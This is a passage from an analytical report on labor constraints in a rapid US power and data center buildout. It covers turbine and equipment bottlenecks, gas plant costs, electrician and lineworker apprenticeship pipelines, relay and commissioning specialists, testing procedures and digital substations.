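Labor intensity can also rise for years across a whole industry. According to the U.S. Department of Labor and U.S. Department of Energy, labor hours per kilowatt for nuclear plants grew by more than half between 1968 and 1979. In a companion report, the U.S. Department of Labor listed stricter safety and environmental rules, poorer sites and lower productivity as possible causes, but did not separate their effects. A labor forecast that holds hours per kilowatt constant through a boom may therefore be too low.

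### Do crews or turbines delay gas plants?

On an earnings call in April 2026, Scott Strazik, the chief executive of turbine maker GE Vernova, told analysts that in many projects gas turbines are "really not the gating item" (GE Vernova, 2026). He said these projects take about three years and that their schedules depend instead on the EPC contractors' work, permits and fuel supply. Partly because of their contractors' schedules, many customers had just bought delivery slots for 2030 even though the company still had some for 2029.

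Those purchases are better evidence than the remark, since a buyer who could use a turbine in 2029 would have little reason to wait. But they don't show that crews were the problem, because an EPC contractor's schedule also depends on its engineers and on deliveries of everything else in the plant.

Strazik also has a reason to play down waits for his own product, and his prices suggest that turbines are still scarce. He told the same analysts that new bids were 10 to 20 percentage points above the prices in the company's backlog. By July the backlog had grown from 100 GW to 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). GE Vernova expected to make about 20 GW a year from the middle of 2026, so the backlog is nearly six years of production.

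Other sources also describe a turbine shortage. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, depending on the model. National Law Review's *How the Data Center Boom Is Squeezing Oilfield Services Companies* puts global orders at 110 GW, compared with 60 to 70 GW of manufacturing capacity. For PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, Brattle's *2025 CONE Report for PJM* (2025) warned that scarce turbines would make it difficult for gas projects not already in development to open by 2028.

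A developer who has a turbine may still have to wait for other equipment and a grid connection. POWER reported that a developer at a June 2026 conference described a four-year wait for a 345-kV circuit breaker. POWER's *Ready, Go, Set* cites an October 2025 analysis in which delivery took an average of 128 weeks for transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear. The grid connection can take longer still. According to the National Law Review article, the median project that gets built starts operating more than five years after applying for a connection.

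Late equipment also wastes labor. To keep construction on schedule, factories have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades, and crews have installed those parts on site later, according to POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*. An owner who hires a crew before the equipment arrives may have to pay people to wait, or let them go and risk not getting them back.

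There is also evidence of a shortage of crews, but it is less specific. *Ready, Go, Set* called equipment the biggest constraint and described workforce limits as rising fast. In June 2025 Paul Marsden, who runs the energy business of the contractor Bechtel, projected a shortfall of 45,000 to 50,000 craft workers on the Gulf Coast alone. A gap that large would matter, since 50,000 workers could build 25 GW of gas plants a year at 4 hours of labor per kilowatt. But this is one contractor's projection for a region that is also building gas export terminals and refineries.

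Crews may well be the main limit for a developer who reserved a turbine years ago and already has its permits. For a developer starting now, getting a turbine and a grid connection probably still takes longer than finding crews.

### Why gas plants cost more

Saul, citing BloombergNEF research, reported that the average cost of a combined-cycle plant rose 66 percent between 2023 and 2025, and that the time needed to bring a gas plant online rose 23 percent. Newer projects cost even more. In August 2026, POWER reported that NRG Energy would build a 1.2-GW plant in Texas for $3.2 billion, or about $2,670 per kilowatt. E3's *Resource Cost (RECOST) Model Updated for Q1 2026* (2026) forecasts a median of about $2,500 per kilowatt for plants opening in 2030, and attributes the near-term increases to a turbine shortage and higher labor and grid connection costs.

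Turbine prices can't explain the whole rise. An increase of 66 percent to $2,157 implies a starting point of about $1,300, so the average plant's cost rose by roughly $860 per kilowatt. Turbine prices have risen steeply, but the National Law Review article forecasts that they will reach only $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. Even if turbines had been free in 2023, other costs would account for at least $260 of the increase.

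Higher wages can't explain the increase of $860 per kilowatt either, because wages are such a small part of a plant's cost. At 4 hours of labor per kilowatt, wages would have to rise by $215 an hour to add that much.

Contractors' charges for risk may account for some of the rest. Several large contractors have stopped offering fixed prices, partly because they can't predict what labor and materials will cost. According to *Ready, Go, Set*, an executive at the engineering firm Worley told a 2025 conference that contractors who still offer fixed prices can charge high premiums. A shortage of workers could therefore raise a plant's price by much more than it raises workers' pay, though a shortage of breakers would have the same effect.

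### Two, five and ten times today's rate

In a takeoff, developers might want to build many times faster than they do now. The table applies the formula to faster building rates, using 50 GW a year as a round figure for the current rate. The low estimates use 4 hours of labor per kilowatt, and the high estimates use 7.9, the 1979 figure for gas. Both assume that electricians do 15 percent of the work.

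| Building rate | Capacity per year | Workers needed | Electricians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 50 GW | 100,000–198,000 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Two times | 100 GW | 200,000–395,000 | 30,000–59,000 |
| Five times | 250 GW | 500,000–988,000 | 75,000–148,000 |
| Ten times | 500 GW | 1.0–2.0 million | 150,000–296,000 |

The low estimate for twice today's rate is almost exactly the size of the workforce that built American power plants in 1979, when the country was much smaller. Doubling would be difficult, but employers have managed a workforce of that size before. At ten times today's rate, power plant construction would need 18 to 36 percent of the country's 821,000 electricians.

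Data centers would add much more demand for electricians. Doubling the rate at which the country adds power capacity would provide an extra 50 GW a year. If this all came from gas plants and went to new data centers, wiring those data centers would take 225,000 to 350,000 electricians, or 27 to 43 percent of the trade. At five times today's rate, wiring the data centers would take more electricians than the country has. If the extra capacity were solar, it would support only about a quarter as many data centers, and wiring them would take 56,000 to 88,000 electricians at double today's rate.

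Transmission projects could also run short of workers. At 6,000 labor hours per mile, building 1,000 miles of high-voltage line a year would take 3,000 workers, and building 10,000 miles would take 30,000. Construction firms employ about 46,000 lineworkers, but many are already busy with repairs and local distribution lines.

Today's factories can make only 60 to 70 GW of gas turbines a year worldwide, so a country building 250 or 500 GW a year would have to use mostly solar and batteries or wait for new turbine factories. Waiting would give it more time to train workers.

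Employers would also need the workers before the new plants started producing power. Suppose each plant takes three years to build and uses a third of its labor each year. If a country is to finish 50 GW this year, 100 GW next year and 200 GW the year after, its crews must do a third of the work on all 350 GW this year. At 4 hours per kilowatt, that takes about 233,000 workers. An estimate based only on the 50 GW finished this year would be 100,000.

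## How fast can new electricians and lineworkers be trained?

It takes four or five years to train an electrician and usually a little less to train a lineworker. But apprentices work on site from the start, so a country that took on many more of them would get some extra labor within months.

### From apprentice to journey-level worker

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, electrical apprentices typically get 2,000 hours of paid on-the-job training a year. In class they study electrical theory, mathematics, blueprint reading, safety and the electrical code. At a training center near Washington, D.C., run by Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), fourth-year apprentices spend only about two days a month in class (Hsu, 2026, *Union electricians welcome data center boom*).

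Apprentices' pay rises as they learn. Fore (2026), in *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat*, reported that apprentices at Local 26 start at about $26 an hour and journey-level electricians there earn about $59.50. A fourth-year apprentice told Hsu he makes $43. If pay roughly tracks output, a beginner would do about 44 percent as much work as a journey-level electrician, and a fourth-year apprentice about 72 percent. This is only a rough guide because pay scales don't measure output and beginners take up their teachers' time.

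Licensing rules vary by state. Texas and Massachusetts both require an exam and 8,000 hours of on-the-job training. In Texas, the training must be under a master electrician, who holds a more senior license. Massachusetts requires the hours to be spread over at least four years and adds 600 hours of classes. Pennsylvania has no statewide license for electricians and leaves licensing to local governments. A license from one state isn't always valid in another. Dropping the license requirement wouldn't speed up training for industrial work much, because contractors would still want people who know how to do it.

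In states that count only hours, apprentices can finish sooner by working overtime. One who works 60 hours a week, or 3,000 hours a year, reaches 8,000 hours in two years and eight months. Whether that apprentice has learned as much as someone who took four years probably depends on how varied the work was.

Many states and training programs also limit how many apprentices may work under each journey-level worker. Massachusetts allows one apprentice per licensed electrician, so a contractor with 40 licensed electricians can put at most 40 apprentices to work. With a limit of one apprentice for every three electricians, the same contractor could use only 13. These limits exist mainly to ensure that a qualified person supervises apprentices, because new workers get hurt more often. Critics say strict limits also protect the wages of people already in the trade.

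A lineworker's apprenticeship commonly takes about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years. Some people first spend a few months at a line school, where they learn to climb poles and prepare for the commercial driver's test. Certification is voluntary, but OSHA requires employers to train anyone who works on or near live lines and to confirm they can do it safely. Apprentices usually start on the ground and on dead lines, then move to live ones under close supervision. A new transmission line stays dead for most of its construction, so its builder can use more beginners than a utility that repairs live lines. But a live line running alongside can still induce a dangerous voltage in the new wire.

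### How many apprentices finish

*Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* (Srikanth, Baker and colleagues, 2024) analyzed federal records on 335,212 construction apprentices who started in 2013 or later. By June 2023, 24.8 percent had completed their programs, 40.1 percent had left early and 35.0 percent were still in training. The often-quoted completion rate of 25 percent is too low because it counts everyone still in training as a failure. If all of them finished, the rate would be about 60 percent.

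Tracking people who started in the same year is a better way to measure completion. According to Social Finance's *Reaching one million active apprentices starts with retention*, 46.8 percent of Americans who started a registered apprenticeship in 2017, in any occupation, finished within six years. Construction apprentices in Wisconsin seem to do better. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Apprenticeship Cancellation Rates By Committee* (2026) shows that 37 percent of those who registered in 2020 had left without finishing by January 2026, so as many as 63 percent may finish.

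None of these figures is for electricians alone. Climate Control News' *Trade completions rise except RAC* reported that 71.7 percent of Australian apprentice electricians who started in 2019 finished, compared with 58.7 percent of all trade apprentices. American apprentice electricians may also finish more often than other construction apprentices, but it is safer to assume that half of them finish than to use the Australian figure.

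Most apprentices who drop out leave early. Of the 2020 starters in Wisconsin, 15 percent left in the first year and 11 percent in the second, but only about as many again in all later years. Dropouts therefore waste less training than the completion rate suggests. Wisconsin's figures also suggest that apprenticeships can expand quickly without a much higher share of apprentices dropping out early. New registrations rose from 1,926 in 2020 to 3,421 in 2023, while the share leaving in the first year rose from 15 to 17 percent.

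Apprentices in union programs finish more often. Srikanth and colleagues found that the odds of leaving early were 77 percent higher for nonunion apprentices. GAO's *Registered Apprenticeship Programs*, a 2005 report by Congress's audit agency, found that 47 percent of construction apprentices finished in programs run jointly by unions and employers, compared with 30 percent in programs run by employers alone. Union programs may be able to choose from more applicants, which could explain part of the gap.

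This gap matters because nonunion programs are growing faster. Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* reports that the number of nonunion construction apprentices has grown by more than 60 percent since 2020, and the number of union apprentices by roughly 20 percent. The association, which lobbies for nonunion contractors, argues that they have more room to expand. This is probably true, because 11 percent of construction workers are in unions but nearly 68 percent of apprentices are in union programs. But if nonunion apprentices keep dropping out more often than union apprentices, the new places will produce fewer electricians than the enrollment figures suggest.

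The federal database doesn't record why apprentices leave. *Apprentice and trainee completion rates 2025*, from Australia's national center for research on vocational training (NCVER), reports that apprentices there left mainly because they were dissatisfied with their pay or working conditions, or for personal reasons. A boom that raised apprentices' pay might lead more of them to stay, though it could also lead some to take full-time jobs before they finish.

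### How fast the trade could grow

Suppose 100 journey-level electricians each take on one apprentice for four years. Half the apprentices finish, and 3 percent of the journey-level electricians leave the trade each year. The number at the end is:

journey-level workers = 100 × (1 − share leaving each year)^years + apprentices × share finishing

This gives 100 × 0.97⁴ + 100 × 0.5, or about 139 workers after four years, growth of 8.5 percent a year. At that rate, there would be about 192 after eight years.

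Electricians have far fewer than one apprentice each. Independent Electrical Contractors estimates that construction had 313,000 to 336,000 registered apprentices in fiscal year 2025. In 2012, the Department of Labor counted 36,742 apprentice electricians, about a third of the apprentices in the ten largest trades. If a third of today's construction apprentices are electricians, there are a little over 100,000, or about one for every seven journey-level electricians.

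RAND, a research institute, found that only about half of American apprenticeships are registered, Construction Dive reported. If that holds for electricians, there are about 200,000 apprentice electricians, registered and unregistered, or one for every three journey-level electricians.

The share of electricians who leave each year is also uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 65,000 departures a year, or 8 percent of the trade, but that figure probably includes apprentices who drop out, whom the formula already counts. Fore cites an estimate of 20,000 retirements a year, or 2.4 percent, which leaves out people who change occupation.

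The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Journey-level workers at the end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 139 | 8.5% |
| 72% of apprentices finish | 160 | 12.5% |
| 30% of apprentices finish | 119 | 4.3% |
| 2.4% of workers leave each year | 141 | 8.9% |
| 8% of workers leave each year | 122 | 5.0% |
| Training takes five years | 136 | 6.3% |
| One apprentice for every three workers | 105 | 1.3% |
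| One apprentice for every seven workers | 96 | −1.1% |

The number of apprentices matters most because it is far below what the example assumes. With one apprentice for every three workers and Social Finance's completion rate of 46.8 percent, the trade grows by 1.0 percent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects similar growth of 0.9 percent a year, although the agreement may be partly coincidence.

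If the country doubled the number of apprentices, to two for every three journey-level electricians, growth in the journey-level workforce would rise to about 5 percent a year. After four years there would be roughly 130,000 more journey-level electricians, well short of the 225,000 to 350,000 needed to wire new data centers if power construction doubled and gas plants supplied the increase.

Apprentices would contribute before they finished training. If 200,000 extra apprentices each did 44 percent as much work as a journey-level electrician, they would add the equivalent of about 90,000 electricians in the first year, before subtracting the time spent teaching them. Early in a takeoff, employers might therefore run short of people qualified to supervise apprentices before they ran short of workers overall.

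Some places have already grown at the rate in the first row of the table. Local 26 has doubled its membership since 2018, to more than 14,700, according to Fore, which works out to about 9 percent a year. But a union local can sign up electricians who trained elsewhere, which a country can do only through immigration.

### Why there aren't more apprentices

Plenty of people want to become electricians. Fore reported that applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from roughly 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places.

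Apprenticeships are scarce because each apprentice needs an employer. A contractor who spends years training someone may lose them to a competitor as soon as they qualify. The contractor also has to believe that there will still be work, and electricians have good reason to worry about that, since nearly one in four of the IBEW's construction members were out of work in the 2008 recession. Snow (2026), in *AI is great if you're an electrician*, points out that people who sign up now may qualify just as the busiest phase of data center construction winds down. In a takeoff that worry could prove wrong, but contractors would have to hire the apprentices before they knew.

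Small programs are another obstacle. According to Construction Dive, RAND found that about a third of registered construction apprenticeship programs had only one active apprentice in 2023. A contractor with one apprentice can't easily take on ten, because someone has to teach the classes and supervise the work.

Technology companies have started paying for training. In 2025 Google gave $15.75 million to the Electrical Training Alliance, which the IBEW and the contractors' association run together, and it announced roughly $20 million more in June 2026, according to the IBEW. Google's *Investing in workforce, energy infrastructure and the policies needed* set a target of training 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices with the first grant. EC&M's *Google and Siemens Invest in Electrical Training to Support Future Infrastructure Needs* (2025) reported that half of that grant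 would go to local training centers in places where Google expects shortages, and the other half to uses such as AI and virtual-reality teaching tools, recruitment and forecasting.

The first grant is about $120 per person in the target, which might pay for a short course but not an apprenticeship. The 100,000 workers are probably mostly already in the trade, so the 30,000 apprentices matter more. If half of them finish, they will add 15,000 electricians, or a little under 2 percent of the trade. In Texas, Google's support is meant to add 1,700 electrical apprentices, double the number otherwise expected, but a single 1-GW data center campus may need more electricians than that.

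Google's grant is also small compared with what the industry already spends. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions, says its members and their contractors spend more than $3 billion a year on apprenticeship training. Contractors would probably take on more apprentices in response to a promise of ten years' work than to a grant of this size.

### Can training be shorter?

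The simplest way to shorten an apprenticeship is to give credit for what people already know. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that people with electrical experience from the military or construction may qualify for a shorter apprenticeship. That makes sense for a Navy electrician who has maintained switchgear for six years, but the number of such people is limited, and the easiest to recruit may already have joined the trade.

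Simulators let apprentices practice finding faults without the risk of electrocution. They may well improve training, but they won't shorten it much if they only replace class time. An apprentice who attends class two days a month spends about 96 days there over four years, so halving that would save about ten working weeks. Saving more time would require licensing boards to count simulator hours as work experience.

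Meta is trying much shorter training. Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* describes free four-week courses for people with no experience, with a job guarantee and $115 million in initial funding. (Some reports give the length as five weeks, which includes travel and onboarding.) According to Equipment World's *Want to Build Data Centers?*, the construction course covers safety, construction math, reading drawings, handling materials, rigging, and an introduction to the electrical, mechanical, plumbing and fiber systems in a data center.

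Union officials dislike the plan. Dorsey Hager, who heads a council of building trades unions in central Ohio, told Current Affairs that five weeks would make "more of an introductory program" (*Meta's Training Camp for Building Data Centers is an Anti-Union Scheme*). His counterpart in southeast Louisiana, Andy O'Brien, said that the first six months of most apprenticeships are only a probationary period. He also expects contractors to teach recruits one task and lay them off when it is done. According to Business Report, unions argue that a four-year apprenticeship produces more well-rounded workers.

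The unions are right that the academy's four-week course can't train an electrician. At 40 hours a week, it lasts 160 hours, or 2 percent of the 8,000 that Texas and Massachusetts require. But nothing in the curriculum suggests that the course is meant to train electricians. Its first 55 graduates, in August 2026, were certified fiber technicians, according to *Workforce Academy Boosts Skilled Trades*. That month Meta (2026) announced that the academy would also work with the building trades unions' registered apprenticeships. If some graduates become apprentices, the course will lead people into the trade as well as offer an alternative to it.

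Short courses could also train helpers to take over work that doesn't need an electrician's skills. Suppose a data center job takes electricians 100 hours, of which 40 go to carrying material, mounting cable trays and pulling cable. If helpers take over those 40 hours and electricians spend 10 hours supervising them, the job needs only 70 hours of electricians' time. The same electricians could then do 43 percent more work, slightly more than the 39 percent gain from four years of training in the model. This would take months, but the gain comes only once, and it would be smaller for contractors who already use apprentices and laborers for these tasks.

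The unions' best argument is that a broadly trained electrician can move from data centers to hospitals or substations when the boom ends, while someone who has only mounted cable trays may have to start training again. A company rushing to finish a data center has little reason to care about that, but the worker does, and so does a country that will need electricians afterward.

### Training in the Second World War

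American industry has split up skilled jobs on a large scale before. In 1940 the government set up Training Within Industry, a service that taught factory supervisors how to train new workers quickly. Its best-known course, which took ten hours, taught supervisors to break a job into steps, show the learner each step and explain what made it go right, watch the learner try it, and check back later. By the end of World War II, more than 1.5 million people had completed one of the service's courses.

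One of its first tasks was to relieve a shortage of lens grinders, who traditionally trained for years. The service's staff studied the work and found that less skilled people could do many of the operations. Grinders then had to learn only the difficult ones and could train in months. Much of the evidence for the program's success comes from the factories' own reports, so it is hard to say how much time the program saved overall.

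The shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, did something similar with welders. They hired huge numbers of people who had never worked in a shipyard and taught many of them to make a few kinds of weld within weeks. Crews built large sections of hull separately and turned them so that beginners could weld flat seams from above, which is much easier than welding overhead. American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships this way. Some hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. The main causes were brittle steel and sharp-cornered hatches, but bad welds contributed.

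Wartime employers had some advantages that electrical contractors lack. The government was buying everything they could make, so they could train people without worrying about a slump in demand. They also kept making the same product, so a welder could repeat one seam on ship after ship. An electrician at a gas plant moves from duct banks to switchgear to motor controls within a few months, and the next plant may have a different layout.

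Electrical mistakes are also harder to catch than flaws in a lens, which an inspector can measure before it leaves the factory. A badly finished medium-voltage cable may look fine and pass its first tests, then fail months after energization. Splitting the work among beginners would therefore require more testing, and qualified testers are scarce too.

Data centers suit the wartime method better than power plants do because they have long rows of nearly identical rooms. A new worker could learn to install one type of cable tray or connect one type of low-voltage cabinet, then repeat that task hundreds of times. Licensed electricians could check each room and do the medium-voltage work.

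## Do commissioning and relay specialists form a separate limit?

Relay technicians and commissioning engineers are a far smaller group than electricians, and they do most of their work near the end of a project, when any delay leaves expensive equipment idle. Most electricians can't stand in for them without more training. A country could therefore have enough electricians and still have to wait for these specialists, although there is little published evidence that this happens often.

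### Testing a high-voltage substation

Technicians usually test the insulation first. They apply a voltage between parts that should be electrically separate and measure the current that leaks through. Too much leakage can mean moisture, dirt or shipping damage. On a transformer, they also compare the input and output voltages to find short-circuited turns in the windings, and measure the windings' resistance to find loose joints. On a circuit breaker, they time how quickly the contacts open.

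Technicians next test the current transformers. A relay can't handle the thousands of amps in a main conductor, so a current transformer produces a small copy, such as 5 amps for every 2,000. Technicians check this ratio and the polarity, which is the direction of the small current. Polarity is critical for a differential relay, which protects equipment by comparing the current going in with the current coming out. If both copies are 4 amps, the difference is 4 − 4 = 0 and the relay does nothing. If an electrician has wired one current transformer backward, the relay calculates 4 − (−4) = 8 and shuts down a healthy power transformer.

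Such mistakes are common enough to worry regulators. Staff from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the organizations that oversee grid reliability surveyed eight power companies and one testing contractor for the *Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021). They reported that current transformer errors cause a significant portion of the relay misoperations that stem from commissioning. The usual errors are a wrong ratio, reversed polarity, or a short circuit that technicians added for safety during testing and forgot to remove.

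Technicians then inject small currents and voltages into each relay to imitate faults. The relay should trip for a fault on the equipment it protects but not for one elsewhere. A three-phase line has three main conductors, so there are seven basic faults: any one conductor touching the ground, any two touching each other, or all three at once. One company in the survey tried only two of the seven, so it could have missed a mistake affecting the other phases.

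A relay's trip signal reaches the breaker through battery-powered control wiring. To test this wiring, technicians operate contacts and pull fuses one by one, and mark off each circuit on the drawing. They must confirm that the right breaker opens and that nothing else does. This catches misplaced wires and unintended paths, but it is slow because there are many combinations to check.

Relays at the two ends of a transmission line often exchange signals to determine whether a fault lies between them. In an end-to-end test, technicians at both substations inject the same simulated fault at the same instant, using GPS clocks. This can reveal problems in the communication link that testing each end separately would miss. FERC describes a 345-kV line that tripped for a fault elsewhere because signals took longer in one direction than in the other. The test requires technicians to be available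 at both substations at the same time, including another company's staff if that company owns the far end.

Control-system checks confirm that every alarm, measurement and command on the operators' screens is linked to the right piece of equipment. Without these checks, a command to open one breaker might open another.

Finally, operators energize the equipment in steps, often starting with a transformer that isn't yet supplying any load. Technicians check that the phases match before operators connect the two sides. Once current flows, technicians measure its size and timing at each relay to catch wiring errors that earlier tests missed. Commissioning isn't complete until the equipment passes these checks at normal voltage and current, so earlier work can't replace them.

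### Testing a data center

Data center builders often divide commissioning into five levels, although the numbering varies. The manufacturer first tests the equipment at the factory. On site, inspectors confirm that it arrived undamaged and that crews installed it correctly. Technicians then start up each machine by itself before testing each complete system, such as the backup generators and their switchgear.

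The last level is the integrated systems test, which covers the power, cooling and control systems together. The computers usually aren't there yet, so the team brings in load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the computers would. Then the team cuts the utility supply. The batteries have to carry the load until the generators take over, and the cooling has to recover before the rooms overheat. The team repeats the test with other failures, such as a generator that won't start.

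This test catches problems between systems that work well separately. For example, the generators may start on time while the cooling pumps stay off because their controls need a manual reset. The test can begin only when all the systems are ready, so one late contractor can delay everyone. Owners can reduce the wait by finishing one hall at a time, so that testers work in the first hall while electricians wire the second.

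### How many specialists there are

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counted 20,720 repairers of powerhouse, substation and relay equipment in May 2025, excluding the self-employed. That is about one for every 40 electricians.

This number is only a rough guide to how many people can commission a substation. O*NET OnLine, the federal occupation database, lists substation mechanics and instrument technicians under *Electrical and Electronics Repairers, Powerhouse, Substation, and Relay*, and many of them maintain equipment that is already in service. But the count leaves out commissioning engineers, and probably most people who test data centers, since their employers may report them as engineers, electricians or engineering technicians.

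Few of the people in the count work for firms that a developer could hire. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, 76 percent worked for electric power companies or local governments, and only about 2,500 worked for utility construction or engineering firms. Seven of the eight power companies in FERC's survey hired contractors for commissioning, so developers and utilities compete for some of the same people.

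The May 2023 count was 24,790, so the occupation appears to have shrunk by 16 percent in two years. Some of that may reflect changes in how employers classify overlapping jobs. Pay growth does not suggest that employers are suddenly competing harder for these workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical and Electronics Installers and Repairers*, their median pay rose from $96,600 in May 2023 to $103,020 in May 2025. That is 3.3 percent a year, close to the 3 percent increase for all workers in the year to May 2025. But most of these workers are at utilities, where pay may respond slowly to demand, so the median could fail to reflect higher offers from data center contractors.

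A rough estimate suggests that data centers would need many more testers than substations would. Suppose the country builds an extra 50 GW of gas plants a year for new data centers, with one substation at each 1-GW plant and another at each 1-GW campus, for a total of 100 substations a year. If each takes 60,000 hours of field labor and a tenth of that is testing, the substations would need 300 full-time testers. Upgrades elsewhere on the grid would add to this.

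Wiring the data centers would take 225,000 to 350,000 electricians, by the earlier estimate. If every 20 hours of their work required one hour of testing, the data centers would need about 11,000 to 17,500 testers. The testing shares for substations and data centers are both guesses. But even if the substation estimate were three times too low and the data center estimate three times too high, data centers would still need about four times as many testers as substations.

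### How long they take to train

NETA, an association of electrical testing companies, certifies technicians who work for the companies it accredits. The requirements in its *Technician Certification* show how long technicians take to become able to run a job.

| Level | Experience | Total training | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, trainee | None | None | Sets up test equipment and takes simple measurements |
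| 2, assistant | 2 years | 200 hours | Does limited testing, usually under direct supervision |
| 3, certified technician | 5 years | 464 hours | Runs routine and moderately complex jobs, and supervises others |
| 4, senior technician | 10 years | 704 hours | Runs large projects with several crews |

Technicians must pass an exam for each level above the first. Technical education can replace at most one year of experience, and that takes two years of study. Technicians at the first two levels generally need someone at level 3 or above to supervise them, so testing companies, like electrical contractors, could run short of supervisors first in a boom.

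Electricians can learn relay work faster than beginners can. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission grid, trains journey-level electricians to become relay specialists in three years. Trainees take an exam every six months, and those who fail two exams leave the program. Some can finish early. A beginner would need seven years in total, including a four-year apprenticeship.

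There are enough electricians to supply these recruits. Moving 20,900 of them into relay work would double the number of relay specialists and take only 2.5 percent of electricians. They would have a good reason to move, since the median relay specialist earns 63 percent more than the median electrician. If half the existing specialists each trained one electrician over three years, the number of specialists would grow by 50 percent, or about 14 percent a year, before subtracting those who leave.

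The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment to grow only 10 percent over ten years, to 22,900. Utilities could train more people than that, but they would have to start before a boom began.

### Do they delay projects?

Most of the evidence that a shortage of testers delays projects comes from statements by companies in the business. TRC Companies (2026), a consultancy, argues that general construction workers can't replace commissioning technicians. When technicians aren't available, it says, a project can wait, use unqualified people or change the order of the work. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how often projects wait. TRC also cites a survey in which 45 percent of construction firms said worker shortages had delayed projects, but that figure covers shortages of all kinds of workers.

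Bonneville's hiring provides more direct evidence. In June 2026 it called its relay trainee job a "difficult-to-fill position" and said employees might receive a bonus for referring candidates, even though the job leads to pay of $85.25 an hour. However, the job may be hard to fill partly because Bonneville opened the vacancy only to current and former federal employees, veterans and a few other groups, and because some trainees have to live near their duty station.

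A shortage could also lead to worse testing instead of longer waits. According to an article in the trade magazine Transformer Technology, the industry has compressed seven to ten years of technician training and mentoring into a few, and some of the new technicians may not understand the equipment they inspect. FERC's staff estimated that effective commissioning could have caught the causes of 18 to 36 percent of the relay misoperations they examined. But the weaknesses they found most often were missing design reviews and a failure to learn from earlier projects, and hiring more technicians would not necessarily fix either.

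It is hard to find a utility filing or grid operator report that attributes a delay to a lack of relay technicians, possibly because these reports often group test crews with other causes of delay, such as late equipment and scheduled line outages. The chapter on combined-cycle plants discussed earlier shows that slow pre-commissioning checks can hold up a project, but not that testers were scarce. On this evidence, a lack of specialists probably delays some projects today, but there is no good reason to think it sets the national pace of construction.

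A sudden boom would be riskier, because many projects would reach their final tests at about the same time. Utilities could let installers test their own work, as four of the eight companies in the survey already did. This would free some specialists, but installers may assume they did the job correctly.

### What software can take over

Some of the specialists' work is desk work. An engineer choosing relay settings uses a computer model to calculate the current that would flow in each possible fault. The engineer then sets thresholds and time delays so that the breakers nearest the fault open first, and those farther away open only if the nearest ones fail. Software can already do much of the calculation. Better AI systems could probably propose settings for a whole substation, check them against those of neighboring substations and write the test plan.

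Software can also run a sequence of simulated faults and compare the relay's response with the expected one. Some companies in FERC's survey already required contractors to use computerized test routines with approved templates. One used a spreadsheet that turned a cell red when a reading was wrong. AI could interpret more of the test results, for example by suggesting that two odd readings come from one reversed current transformer.

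Checking drawings may be the most valuable use of software, because it can catch errors before electricians wire anything. FERC recommends that the commissioning group review the design before construction, but most of the companies surveyed didn't require this. Software could compare every wiring diagram with its schematic in minutes and leave a specialist to resolve the conflicts.

On-site work limits how much software can help. If a third of specialists' time went to desk work and software took over all of it, the same people could commission 50 percent more projects. They would still have to connect test leads, open and close test switches, inspect equipment and put everything back afterward.

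Someone also needs the authority to act on the results. Most of the companies surveyed gave that authority to their own staff rather than to contractors, and one didn't let contractors change the design or installation. Similarly, in a public tender on BidNet Direct for testing 69-kV relays, the owner supplies the values for the end-to-end tests, and the contractor writes the test plan and provides NETA-certified technicians to carry it out. Even if an AI system judged every result correctly, a utility would still have to decide to rely on its judgments before energizing a line.

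Using one AI system for every desk task would also make the checks less independent. If the system misunderstood how a line should work, it could put the same mistake into both the relay settings and the expected test results, so the relay would pass. A separate system, or a human specialist working from the original requirements, would be more likely to notice the mistake.

### Digital substations

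In a conventional substation, copper wires carry measurements from the yard to the relays and trip signals back to the breakers, and many of these signals need their own wires. IEC 61850, an international standard for substation communication, allows utilities to replace much of this wiring with data links. Devices called merging units, often placed near the equipment, digitize current and voltage measurements, commonly at 4,800 samples a second on a 60-hertz grid. The relays receive these samples over optical fiber and send trip commands back as digital messages.

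Replacing copper wires with fiber cables leaves fewer connections to make and test. Suppose a substation has 20 breakers, each with 50 wires running to the control building. At ten minutes per wire, checking all 1,000 would take about 167 hours. If two fiber cables replaced the 50 wires from each breaker, technicians would have only 40 cables to check. The saving would be smaller than these counts suggest, because short copper wires would still connect the breakers and current transformers to the merging units. Technicians would also still have to test insulation, polarity and breaker timing, and take measurements after energization.

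Digital links also make testing easier to automate. Technicians can put a relay in test mode and send it simulated messages without disconnecting wires, and they can do more of this testing in a factory before the equipment ships. In a conventional substation, they have to track every temporary wire and switch change so they can reverse it later. A digital system can record such changes automatically, but a technician can still forget to take a relay out of test mode.

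The specialists need new skills in computer networks, clock synchronization, cybersecurity and the files that define which devices exchange messages. A technician can trace a dead copper circuit with a meter, but has to examine network traffic when a relay fails to respond to a message because of an error in a configuration file. One failed network switch or bad time signal can affect several relays at once, so utilities install backups, which also need testing.

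During a boom, a utility with a proven digital design could reuse it and save testing time at each new substation. A utility that has used only copper wiring would first have to retrain its relay technicians, while keeping enough people who understand its older substations.

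## Are there enough welders for gas plants, pipelines and reactors?

The United States has more than 400,000 welders, but most work in factories, and few could weld the high-pressure pipe in a gas plant, pipeline or reactor. Probably tens of thousands can do that work. That should be enough for the gas plants that turbine makers can equip in the next few years, but on the Gulf Coast, gas export terminals and refineries also need these welders.

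### How a welder qualifies

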